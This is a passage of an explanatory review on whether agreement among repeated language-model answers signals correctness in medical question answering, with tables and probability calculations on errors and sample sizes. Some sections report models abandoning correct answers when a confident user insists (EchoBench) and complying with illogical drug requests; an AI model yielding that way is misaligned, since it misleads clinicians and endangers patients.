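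Good calibration on one set of questions doesn't carry over to harder ones. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated on these medical exams, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on graduate-level science questions it was wrong about 48% of the time when at least 80% of its runs agreed. That figure is approximate because students on a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the exact model version, as Althoubi (2026) notes in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also reports that agreement between runs overstated the accuracy of o1, a Gemini model and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult clinical problems, and did so even more for smaller models.

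### A pre-registered test of seven open models

*Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares preventing unreliable answers through more deliberate prompting with detecting them through disagreement. The researchers registered their plan publicly before the analysis, which makes it harder to choose a measure afterwards because it gives favourable results. They ran seven open models on their own computers, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the entropy of the answers with their correctness.

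Prompting did not reliably help. Of 176 comparisons between a prompting technique and a plain question, 52 were significantly better and 54 significantly worse. Disagreement did identify errors, but how well depended on the question set. The last column shows how much accuracy rose when the researchers kept only the half of the answers with the least disagreement:

| Question set | AUROC (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
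|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 |

All four intervals lie above 0.5, and all four gains were larger than those from withholding the same number of answers at random. But an AUROC of 0.56 is only slightly better than chance. If a hospital used disagreement to check emergency decisions, a wrong answer would have a higher risk score than a right one only 56% of the time.

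Disagreement identified wrong answers better on LongHealth than on the emergency questions because LongHealth's wrong answers were less consistent relative to its correct ones. On LongHealth, agreement between runs averaged 0.94 for correct answers and 0.77 for incorrect ones. On the emergency questions, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. The correct answer in the emergency set is where the patient actually went, which may depend on things the record leaves out, such as whether anyone is at home to help. A model could therefore make the same reasonable prediction every time and still be wrong.

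On free-text answers, Eryılmaz and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.692 when they grouped answers by entailment and 0.686 with simpler rules, so the grouping method does not explain the weaker results. They recommend using disagreement to decide which answers need review, "never as a certificate of correctness".

### What withholding answers achieves

Abstention means withholding the least consistent answers or passing those questions to a person. It can greatly raise the accuracy of the remaining answers, but some of the improvement may come from avoiding hard questions.

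*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention on 706 pairs of medical images and questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at a temperature of 1. As in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a separate low-temperature run produced the answer graded for accuracy. The system withheld that answer if the entropy of the 15 runs was above 0.3. This limit, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is about 1 bit, so a question whose answers split nine to six could still pass.

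GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 it still answered. GPT-4.1 improved less, from 54.8% to 63.8%, but still answered 499. A breakdown of GPT-4o's results by type of question shows where its gain came from:

| Question | Accuracy on all | Still answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of scan is this? | 81.6% | 114 of 125 | 84.2% |
| In which plane is the image? | 71.2% | 105 of 125 | 79.0% |
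| Which organ does it show? | 69.6% | 75 of 125 | 77.3% |
| What is abnormal? | 13.6% | 11 of 125 | 36.4% |
| What is the diagnosis? | 34.0% | 29 of 206 | 48.3% |

Most of the remaining questions were easy ones about the type of scan, the plane and the organ. Even if accuracy within each row had not changed, this shift in the mix would have raised overall accuracy from 51.7% to about 69%, which accounts for roughly 18 of the 25 percentage points gained. It is useful to know that a whole category is too hard for the model, but a tester could learn this from a small graded sample, without running every question 15 times.

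Disagreement also helped identify wrong answers within each category, though not enough on the questions where a radiologist would most want help. After filtering, GPT-4o answered 11 of the 125 questions about abnormalities and got four right. A hospital planning to ask mainly about abnormalities and diagnoses should therefore not expect 76% accuracy. To avoid misleading such hospitals, researchers can report abstention results separately for each kind of question, or test the system on the mix of questions its users will ask.

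### Why one very large study found almost no link

By contrast, Shyr and colleagues concluded from the largest set of runs in this field that, in general, repeatability did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. They ran each combination of 608 patient cases, three models and five prompts 100 times, which produced 912,000 answers. Each prompt asked for a different style of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses or updating probabilities.

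The comparison with accuracy used only GPT-4's answers to 518 licensing exam questions, a total of 259,000 runs. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ statistically significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. For the fifth, which asked the model to reason from symptoms, signs and laboratory results, token probabilities were more concentrated when the diagnosis was correct.

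Chance alone is unlikely to explain why Shyr and colleagues found no link between disagreement and wrong answers. They tested for a difference between groups and did not report an AUROC, but either analysis should have detected a strong link. Even if only 50 of the 518 diagnoses had been wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 would have been more than four standard errors above 0.5.

A more likely reason is the way they measured repeatability. They compared the embeddings of whole outputs, including the reasoning, and the diagnosis may be only a few words at the end. Two runs can describe the same patient in nearly the same way and then name different diseases, or name the same disease after different arguments. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared pairs of models drawn from a set of six. On average, 81% of their clinical answers agreed, but the overlap in the medical concepts they cited was only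 9%. Runs of a single model would probably share more of their reasoning, but a similarity score for the whole text could still easily miss agreement on the final answer.

Their accuracy labels are another possible weakness. The labels came from an earlier study in which physicians graded GPT-4's answers to the same questions. Grading a separate answer is not a mistake in itself, and Farquhar and colleagues did so too, but some labels would no longer be correct if the earlier answers came from a different version of GPT-4 or from different settings. For example, suppose the true AUROC was 0.70, and 30% of the cases labelled wrong and 10% of those labelled right had since changed. If these changes were unrelated to repeatability, the measured AUROC would be 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.62. Outdated labels would therefore weaken the measured link, but they would have to be very common to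 hide it completely.

The temperature of 0.5 probably matters less. In the early test on open-ended questions, agreement identified errors about equally well at 0.5 and at 1. That test also used questions from the licensing exam, and its prompts had the models put their final answer in brackets. It therefore supports comparing diagnoses rather than whole texts. Someone could settle the matter with Shyr and colleagues' data by extracting the final diagnosis from each output, having physicians grade it, and recalculating the AUROC.

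### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Repeating a question ten or fifteen times takes ten or fifteen times as much computation as asking once. This is worthwhile only if it identifies wrong answers better than methods that use less, such as asking the model how confident it is or using the token probabilities of a single answer.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods of all three kinds on open-ended diagnosis, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. On cases from medical exams, agreement between runs was best at separating right from wrong diagnoses, and stated confidence did poorly. But on two sets of doctor-patient conversations, stated confidence did better than the other two kinds.

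The researchers also revealed each case in stages, from a single sentence to the full record, and checked whether confidence rose with accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three sets. The correlation between agreement rate and accuracy was 0.83 on the exam cases, 0.36 on real conversations and 0.11 on synthetic ones. Each correlation is based on only six points, one for each stage, and measures whether average confidence rises as information accumulates, not how well either measure identifies individual wrong answers.

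Ren and colleagues use the example of a patient who reports only a fever to explain why agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are correct. The patient could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but flu is so common in training text that the model outputs "flu" nearly every time. Its answers agree even though a fever alone is far too little information for a diagnosis.

Averaging token probabilities has a different flaw, because near-certain later tokens can hide an uncertain first one. In another of their examples, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but the other four were almost certain after that. The average probability was 0.754, which looks fairly confident.

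This problem is smaller when the answer is a single letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports AUROCs of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, using the token probabilities from one answer. These are as high as many results from repeated sampling, which requires much more computation. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and many medical questions don't come with answer options.

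In Testoni and Calixto's tests, semantic entropy did better overall than stated confidence or token probabilities. For two reasoning models, they also tested a simple formula that needs only one run per question. It is based on the length of the reasoning, the number of questions the model wrote in it, and the number of times the word "Wait" appeared. Fitted to 40% of the clinical questions and tested on the rest, the formula came close to semantic entropy. In the less common specialties, it still worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped much less with s1.1-32B.

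Stated confidence is often too high, even when it ranks answers well. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* reports that the calibration of stated confidence varies between models and medical specialties, and that a highly accurate model can still be overconfident. How well agreement predicts accuracy also depends on the model. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026) found that agreement correlated moderately with accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but not significantly for GPT-4o.

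Even turning on a model's reasoning mode can change what agreement and token probabilities indicate about its answers. Althoubi ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with the mode on and off, eight times per question, on mathematics, science and general academic questions. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. For the smaller model, the chance that two wrong answers matched on graduate-level science questions rose from 65% to 77%. A high token probability for the smaller model's answer was a sign that the answer was right with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on.

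## Errors that repeat, and variation that is not error

Disagreement scores, such as the agreement rate and entropy, depend only on how often each answer appears, so they cannot show by themselves which answer is true. If every "yes" in a set of runs became "no" and every "no" became "yes", both scores would stay the same, but every right answer would become wrong.

Suppose a model answers three yes/no questions ten times each:

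| Question | Correct answer | Answers given | Agreement rate | Entropy (bits) | Runs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can warfarin, an anticoagulant, harm an unborn baby? | Yes | 10 yes | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |
| Is the antibiotic tetracycline safe late in pregnancy? | No | 10 yes | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do patients on apixaban need routine clotting tests? | No | 5 yes, 5 no | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

A tester without the answer key can't tell the first question from the second. The third is more informative because, if only one answer can be right, a five-five split means at least five runs are wrong. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum on the number of errors, but every run could still be wrong, even when they all agree.

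Disagreement between repeated answers can still predict errors if a model is usually more consistent when it is right. On the emergency questions that Eryılmaz and colleagues used, however, the models were barely more consistent when they were right.

### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

Self-consistent errors can come from false or outdated training text. If a guideline changed last year, the training text may include hundreds of pages with the old advice and only a few with the new, and the model may give the old advice on every run.

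Widespread myths have a similar effect. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 open models changed when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, most of the errors stayed the same. On Med-HALT, which covers medical questions, a much larger share of the answers changed. We would expect this if myths lead to repeated errors and missing knowledge leads to guesses.

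Some repeated errors come from a model's general tendencies. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo never recommended self-care, and a model may favor one position in a list of options. Farquhar and colleagues also list systematic failures of reasoning as a cause.

Repeated runs can all agree on a nonsensical answer when the question contains a false premise, because each run repeats that premise. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) tested five leading models with requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs are related. Such a request might treat a brand-name drug and its generic version as two different medicines. The models went along with up to 100% of the requests, even though they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

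Pressure from the user can also make an error repeat. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user insists on a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. For medical models such as LLaVA-Med the figure was over 95%, though part of that reflects a general failure to follow instructions. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians were the most effective, so a doctor who types a mistaken diagnosis into the question may get it back on every run.

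### Larger models, fewer varying errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors. When a model answered a question wrongly at temperature 0, they asked it the same question 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions.

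Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Repeating a question can therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as models grow. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern, because a better model would repeatedly give the right answer and be marked wrong each time. The researchers checked 300 of the automated grades by hand and disagreed with only one, but this check does not rule out mistakes in the keys.

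They then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error, using four models and both sets of questions:

| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because they did not vary, so each one ties with the right answers that did not vary and looks safer than those that did. If 80% of the right answers did not vary, the AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The other two rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those methods to fail. Those methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, so a tester can't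 rely on them to catch what repetition misses.

The questions were not clinical and the models date from 2024. Still, Althoubi saw a similar pattern after turning on a model's reasoning mode.

### Steady wrong answers to medical questions

Ganesh and colleagues give an example from Med-HALT in which a 24-year-old woman who is 28 weeks pregnant has a fever, chills and painful joints, and is being tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-trained version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, both chose the wrong treatment. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama 3 8B changed its choice from one order to the next. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, even though tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and another option, amoxicillin, does not. Both models would have received the same mark for this question on an ordinary exam. A clinician who tried several versions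 of the question would have been warned by the first model's changing answers but falsely reassured by the second model's consistency.

Across the whole of Med-HALT, two models with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in how often their answers changed:

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

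For both models, accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across the orders. The last column counts a question if even one order led to a different choice, so it would rise with the number of orders tried. It also measures reproducibility, because Ganesh and colleagues changed the prompt and, rather than sampling at random, took the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability.

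The same study tested whether four common warning scores are better at detecting inconsistency or error. On TruthfulQA, all four differed significantly between answers that changed with the prompt and answers that did not, but none did between right and wrong answers. On Med-HALT, three of the four also separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that such scores detect consistency, not correctness, but their medical results suggest that the scores also detect errors when those errors tend to be guesses. The test compared averages across models, so it can't show how often a score would correctly classify a single answer.

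Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, shows how little agreement can mean for a weak model. The study used models small enough for a rural clinic to run on an ordinary computer. It put each question in five wordings, including plain language, formal language and an instruction to answer as a physician. The temperature was 0, so this too was a test of rewording. These are the results for four models on 200 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

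| Model | Average agreement between wordings | Same answer to all five | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.70 | 19.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 63.5% | 40.0% |

The most consistent of the four models was the least accurate. A fifth model, Meditron 7B, scored lower still, largely because it had not been trained to follow instructions and often failed to pick an option. The gaps in accuracy among the other four are small enough here to be due to chance, but on questions about research abstracts, Gemma 2 scored 33% and Llama 3.2 scored 65%.

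Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five wordings on 127 of the 200 exam questions. Of those answers, 77 were wrong and 50 (39%) were right. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 30 times (41%), so a clinic would have gained nothing by trusting Gemma 2 more when its answers agreed.

Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have acquired consistent errors from the larger model it was trained to imitate, but the study did not test this explanation.

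### One invented detail in the patient's notes

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) at Mount Sinai in New York tested how language models respond to a false premise in an otherwise ordinary case. They used 300 short patient cases that physicians had checked, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the non-existent test result meant.

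Six models hallucinated in an average of 66% of cases under default settings. The highest rate without safeguards was 83% (Medical Economics, 2025). Adding an instruction designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly improve the results.

The temperature result suggests that random sampling was not the main cause of the errors. If a model usually ignored the invented detail and only occasionally accepted it, choosing the most probable token each time should have removed most of the errors. In many cases, accepting the detail was probably the model's usual response.

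But a model's usual response to a case may not be its response on every run. Suppose one case misleads a model in 70% of runs at the default temperature and another misleads it in every run. Both would probably mislead it at temperature 0. Ten runs at the default temperature would give mixed results for the first case 97% of the time, and never for the second. We can't tell from the experiment which kind of case is more common, because its 5,400 outputs include only one for each combination of 300 cases, six models and three conditions. Running each case ten times at the default temperature would show how many cases mislead the model on only some runs and how many on all ten.

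Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran a similar test on GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs. Adding a single instruction reduced this to 7.67%. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but much better with a warning. It probably had enough knowledge to doubt most of the invented details but used it only when prompted to. The warning may instead have made it doubt everything, so a hospital that adopts such an instruction should also test it on cases in which every detail is real.

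The Mount Sinai group published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, lists nine leading models and more than a million prompts. The false claims came from real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and short cases written by physicians. In the announcement's example, a discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

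ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 basic prompts. The rate was 46.1% for hospital notes and 8.9% for social media posts. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions, and an appeal to authority made acceptance more likely, as *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes.

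This study asked each question once in neutral wording and ten more times, each with a different logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority. Because all eleven prompts were worded differently, the results show how much persuasion affects the answers, but not whether a model that accepts the cold milk advice once would accept it again if given the same prompt.

### How many unanimous answers are wrong

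Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 80% of questions. Its runs are unanimous on 85% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. For 1,000 questions, that gives:

| | Unanimous | Not unanimous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Share wrong | 10.5% | 50% | 20% |

In general, if a is the model's accuracy, r the share of right answers that are unanimous and w the share of wrong answers that are unanimous, then

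share of unanimous answers that are wrong = (1 − a)w / [(1 − a)w + ar].

In this example, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.68) ≈ 0.105. Unanimity is useful because it roughly halves the error rate, but about one in ten unanimous answers is still wrong. A clinician who stops checking them will accept 80 of the model's 200 errors.

Suppose a better model replaces this one and, in line with the findings of Tan and colleagues, improves only on errors that varied. It corrects 100 of the 120 varying errors and none of the 80 repeated ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If 85% of its right answers are still unanimous, it gives 765 unanimous right answers and 80 unanimous wrong ones. The model makes half as many errors, but the share of its unanimous answers that are wrong falls only from 10.5% to 9.5%. Repetition now misses 80 of the 100 remaining errors, or 80%,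 compared with 40% before.

These rates are invented, and real ones can be much better or much worse. For Gemma 2 in Hariprasad's test, 61% of the answers that stayed the same across wordings were wrong. A hospital can estimate its own rate by grading a sample of unanimous answers. People are tempted to skip this step because those answers look safe.

### When different answers are all acceptable

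A split proves that some runs are wrong only if a single answer can be right. Many clinical questions have several acceptable answers. Suppose a patient with mild pneumonia is allergic to penicillin, and that either doxycycline or azithromycin would be a reasonable antibiotic. Two models give these answers in ten runs:

| Model | Answers | Agreement rate | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 doxycycline, 5 azithromycin | 0.5 | 10 of 10 |
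| Second | 9 doxycycline, 1 amoxicillin | 0.9 | 9 of 10 |

The second model looks far more reliable, but amoxicillin is a type of penicillin and could cause a severe allergic reaction. To avoid being misled, testers can ask clinicians to list the acceptable answers before the first run, then report both the agreement rate and the share of runs that gave a listed answer. The agreement rate still matters because two doctors who share a patient could act on different answers.

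Differences in emphasis are usually harmless. In the anticoagulant case, one answer might begin with the risk of bleeding and another with the risk of stroke. If both recommend seven days and mention both risks, the patient gets the same advice.

### When the question leaves something out

Answers can also differ because the question lacks a detail that the answer depends on. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child without stating the child's weight. At 15 mg per kilogram, a 10 kg child needs 150 mg and a 20 kg child needs 300 mg. If five answers are calculated for 10 kg and five for 20 kg, the entropy is 1 bit, although every calculation is correct.

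To find the cause, the tester can add the missing weight and repeat the question. If all ten runs give 150 mg for a 10 kg child, the missing weight caused the whole disagreement, and the right response is to ask parents for the child's weight. If the answers still differ, the remaining variation reflects the model's uncertainty about the dose itself.

It would be more dangerous here if all ten runs gave 300 mg without asking about weight. Every answer would then depend on the same hidden assumption, and a 10 kg child would get twice the correct dose. When the answers differ, the tester can at least see that something is missing.

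In *The model student* (2024), a study of GPT-4 on biomedical exams, researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a figure from a scientific paper without showing it the figure, and it described one that did not exist. They repeated the request 24 times. Nine answers again described imaginary figures, each with different content. The other 15 asked for a description of the figure or said that GPT-4 could not describe it. An agreement rate would have shown only that GPT-4 was inconsistent, but anyone who read the answers would have seen that the figure was missing. It therefore helps to count requests for more information as a separate kind of answer, and to look at what they ask for.

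### Rewording the question

Rewording can expose errors that depend on irrelevant features of the prompt. The simplest version is to shuffle the answer options, which showed that Llama 3 8B had no stable answer for the pregnant patient. Shuffling would also expose a model that always picks the first option, which repeating the same prompt could not do.

Errors that come from a firm misconception persist when the tester rewords the question. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline whatever the order, and 77 of Gemma 2's wrong answers stayed the same across all five wordings. Rewording also fails to expose a false premise that every version of the question contains. The tester has to question such a premise directly, for example by asking in a separate session whether the laboratory test in the notes exists.

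Rewording can create errors too. In Hariprasad's study, Phi-3 Mini answered 48% of the exam questions correctly with almost no instructions, and 26.5% when the prompt told it to answer as a physician. Disagreement between those two versions would partly reflect a bad prompt. Testers can guard against this by checking that each wording gives similar accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Asking a second model

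A second model helps detect repeated errors if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6%. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have exposed most of Qwen's repeated errors. This does not prove that the two models' errors are independent, which would require knowing how often Llama makes repeated errors on other questions.

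The researchers also trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a classifier trained on the first model's own activity. On self-consistent errors from questions not used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Large models from a different family helped most, though even a small one helped somewhat. The method needs graded examples and access to both models' internal activity, so it will not work with most commercial chatbots, and hospitals that use those can only compare the answers.

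False premises are a harder test, because very different models accept them. All five models in *When helpfulness backfires* complied with illogical drug requests at high rates, and every model in the first Mount Sinai experiment elaborated on invented details in at least half of cases by default. If two models each accept a false detail most of the time, their answers will often agree.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Of the 760 unanimous answers, 680 were right and 80 wrong. Suppose a second model agrees with 90% of the right ones, and the hospital accepts only answers on which both models agree:

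| Share of the wrong answers that the second model repeats | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 612 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 612 | 40 | 6.1% |
| 95% | 612 | 76 | 11.0% |

Checking answers against a second model is very effective if that model repeats few of the first model's errors. If it repeats nearly all of them, the accepted answers are slightly more likely to be wrong than they would be without the check, because the second model rejects a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. A hospital should measure how often two models share errors on the kinds of questions it asks, including some with false premises, before it treats their agreement as confirmation.

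### Checking against sources

Looking up the answer can correct even an error that every run and every model repeats, because it brings in information that the model may lack. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside monitoring system and cites results for another system, MedROAD V2. Requiring web searches reduced MedROAD V2's hallucination rate from roughly 10% to roughly 3%, but answers took three to five times as long. The bedside system uses a quicker check, rejecting any summary that contains a number it can't trace to the data in the prompt. This catches invented numbers but not real numbers that the model has misinterpreted.

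Retrieval can also introduce variation. Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages along with the questions, and many answers that had been wrong or unstable became consistently right. But many repeated errors became unstable, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. That change is a partial improvement for testers, since repeating and rewording a question can detect an error that varies. A single search, like a single answer, is therefore only one sample of the possible results.

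The source has to be trustworthy and separate from the material that may contain the error. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, the models accepted false claims about five times as often from hospital notes as from social media. A check that compares an answer only with the patient's notes would confirm the cold milk advice, because the notes contain it. To catch that error, the system must look up the advice in an independent reference, such as a current treatment guideline.

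## How many repetitions are needed

The right number of repetitions depends on the purpose. A tester can estimate a model's average exam score by asking each question once, but needs about 300 runs of one question to find an answer that the model gives 1% of the time. Most of the numbers in this section come from simple probability, assuming that the runs are independent and the answer distribution does not change during the test.

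### Finding a rare answer

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question with probability q. A single run misses it with probability 1 − q, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of runs that brings this chance to 95%, and the chance with only five runs:

| How often the model gives the answer | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in five runs |
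|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 67% |
| 10% | 29 | 41% |
| 5% | 59 | 23% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |

In the anticoagulant case, a tester would need 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing "fourteen days", which has a probability of 0.1.

Clinical studies usually ask each question only once or a few times. In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, researchers ran 60 scenarios about abnormal cervical screening results three times for each model and prompt in March 2026. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a study of advice on a childhood bleeding disorder, asked each question once. It recommends that future studies repeat high-risk questions at least three to five times and report the variability of rare safety outcomes. But if a failure occurs 5% of the time, five runs would miss it in 77% of tests.

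Three runs per scenario can still show how common failures are across a whole set of scenarios, although they can't show that any particular scenario is safe. Sixty scenarios with three runs each give 180 answers. If each answer had a 5% chance of being dangerous, a tester would expect about nine dangerous answers.

### What identical answers rule out

The same formula works in reverse when every run gives the same answer. After n identical answers, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a different one is

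1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the chance of a different answer on each run were higher than about 3/n, all n runs would give the usual answer less than 5% of the time.

| Identical answers in a row | Upper bound on the chance of a different answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

For about 30 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound. Five identical answers are compatible with a model that would give different advice to almost half of the people who ask. The true chance is often much lower than the bound, especially for a model that rarely changes its answers to similar questions, but five runs alone are not enough to establish this.

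### Estimating how often a model gives an answer

To estimate the share of runs that give a particular answer, a tester needs enough runs to make the margin of error acceptably small. If the true share is p, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

When 60% of runs give a particular result, estimating that share from ten runs has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 runs, and 5 points takes about 369, because halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The 100 runs that Shyr and colleagues used for each combination of case, model and prompt would be enough for a margin of 10 points.

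*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) shows the same pattern in practice. Researchers ran a model 5,000 times on one image and drew random subsets of increasing size from the ratings. The standard deviation fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They chose 50 runs per image because the curve was nearly flat from there, but that cutoff is a matter of judgment, since going from 50 to 200 runs would still halve the error.

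The agreement rate also tends to be too high when there are few runs, because the tester takes whichever answer is most common in those runs as the modal answer, rather than choosing it beforehand. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, so that the true rate is 0.50. The measured rate would average 0.69 with five runs, 0.62 with ten and 0.54 with a hundred.

### Why entropy comes out too low

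Entropy has the corresponding bias and makes answers look less scattered than they are. A small sample can miss rare answers completely, and chance makes the shares of the others more uneven. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the average shortfall, which for K possible answers and n runs is roughly

(K − 1)/(2n) nats.

The anticoagulant question has three possible answers, so ten runs should underestimate its entropy by about 2/20 = 0.10 nats, or 0.14 bits. The true entropy is 1.30 bits, and an exact calculation gives an average estimate of 1.13 bits from ten runs, slightly below the 1.15 bits predicted by this approximation.

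*Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) describes the simplest correction, the Miller–Madow estimator, which estimates the shortfall using the number of different answers observed instead of K, then adds it back. This helps when the runs have produced most of the possible answers. When every run gives the same answer, the correction adds nothing, even if the model could give others.

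Variability is harder to measure in free-text answers because a model may have dozens of possible answers. Ten runs can't give an entropy above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, however many answers the model could produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared ten-run estimates for five open models with the semantic entropy from 100 runs. The mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68 on a set of general-knowledge questions, and between 1.64 and 2.04 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, which can have up to 15 reference answers each.

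McCabe and colleagues corrected for unseen answers with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. The share of runs whose answer appeared only once estimates the chance that the next run will give a new answer. If ten runs give one answer six times, another three times and a third once, the estimate is 10%. If all ten answers differ, the estimate is 100%, and the tester has seen few of the answers the model can give. Combined with a measure of how similar the answers are in meaning, this correction reduced the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83.

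No correction removes the problem entirely. McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that methods with less bias can vary more from one sample to the next. They developed a newer method for small samples and tested it on 72 simulated distributions with ten draws each. It had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible answers than draws.

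Underestimating entropy does little harm if a tester only wants to rank questions by risk, as long as the riskier questions still get higher scores. It matters more when a system flags answers above a fixed entropy limit. If a hospital chose the limit using 15 runs per question and later cut the number to five, the entropies would tend to fall and the system would flag fewer answers, even though the model had not changed. Entropies from studies with different numbers of runs are also not directly comparable.

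### More questions or more runs

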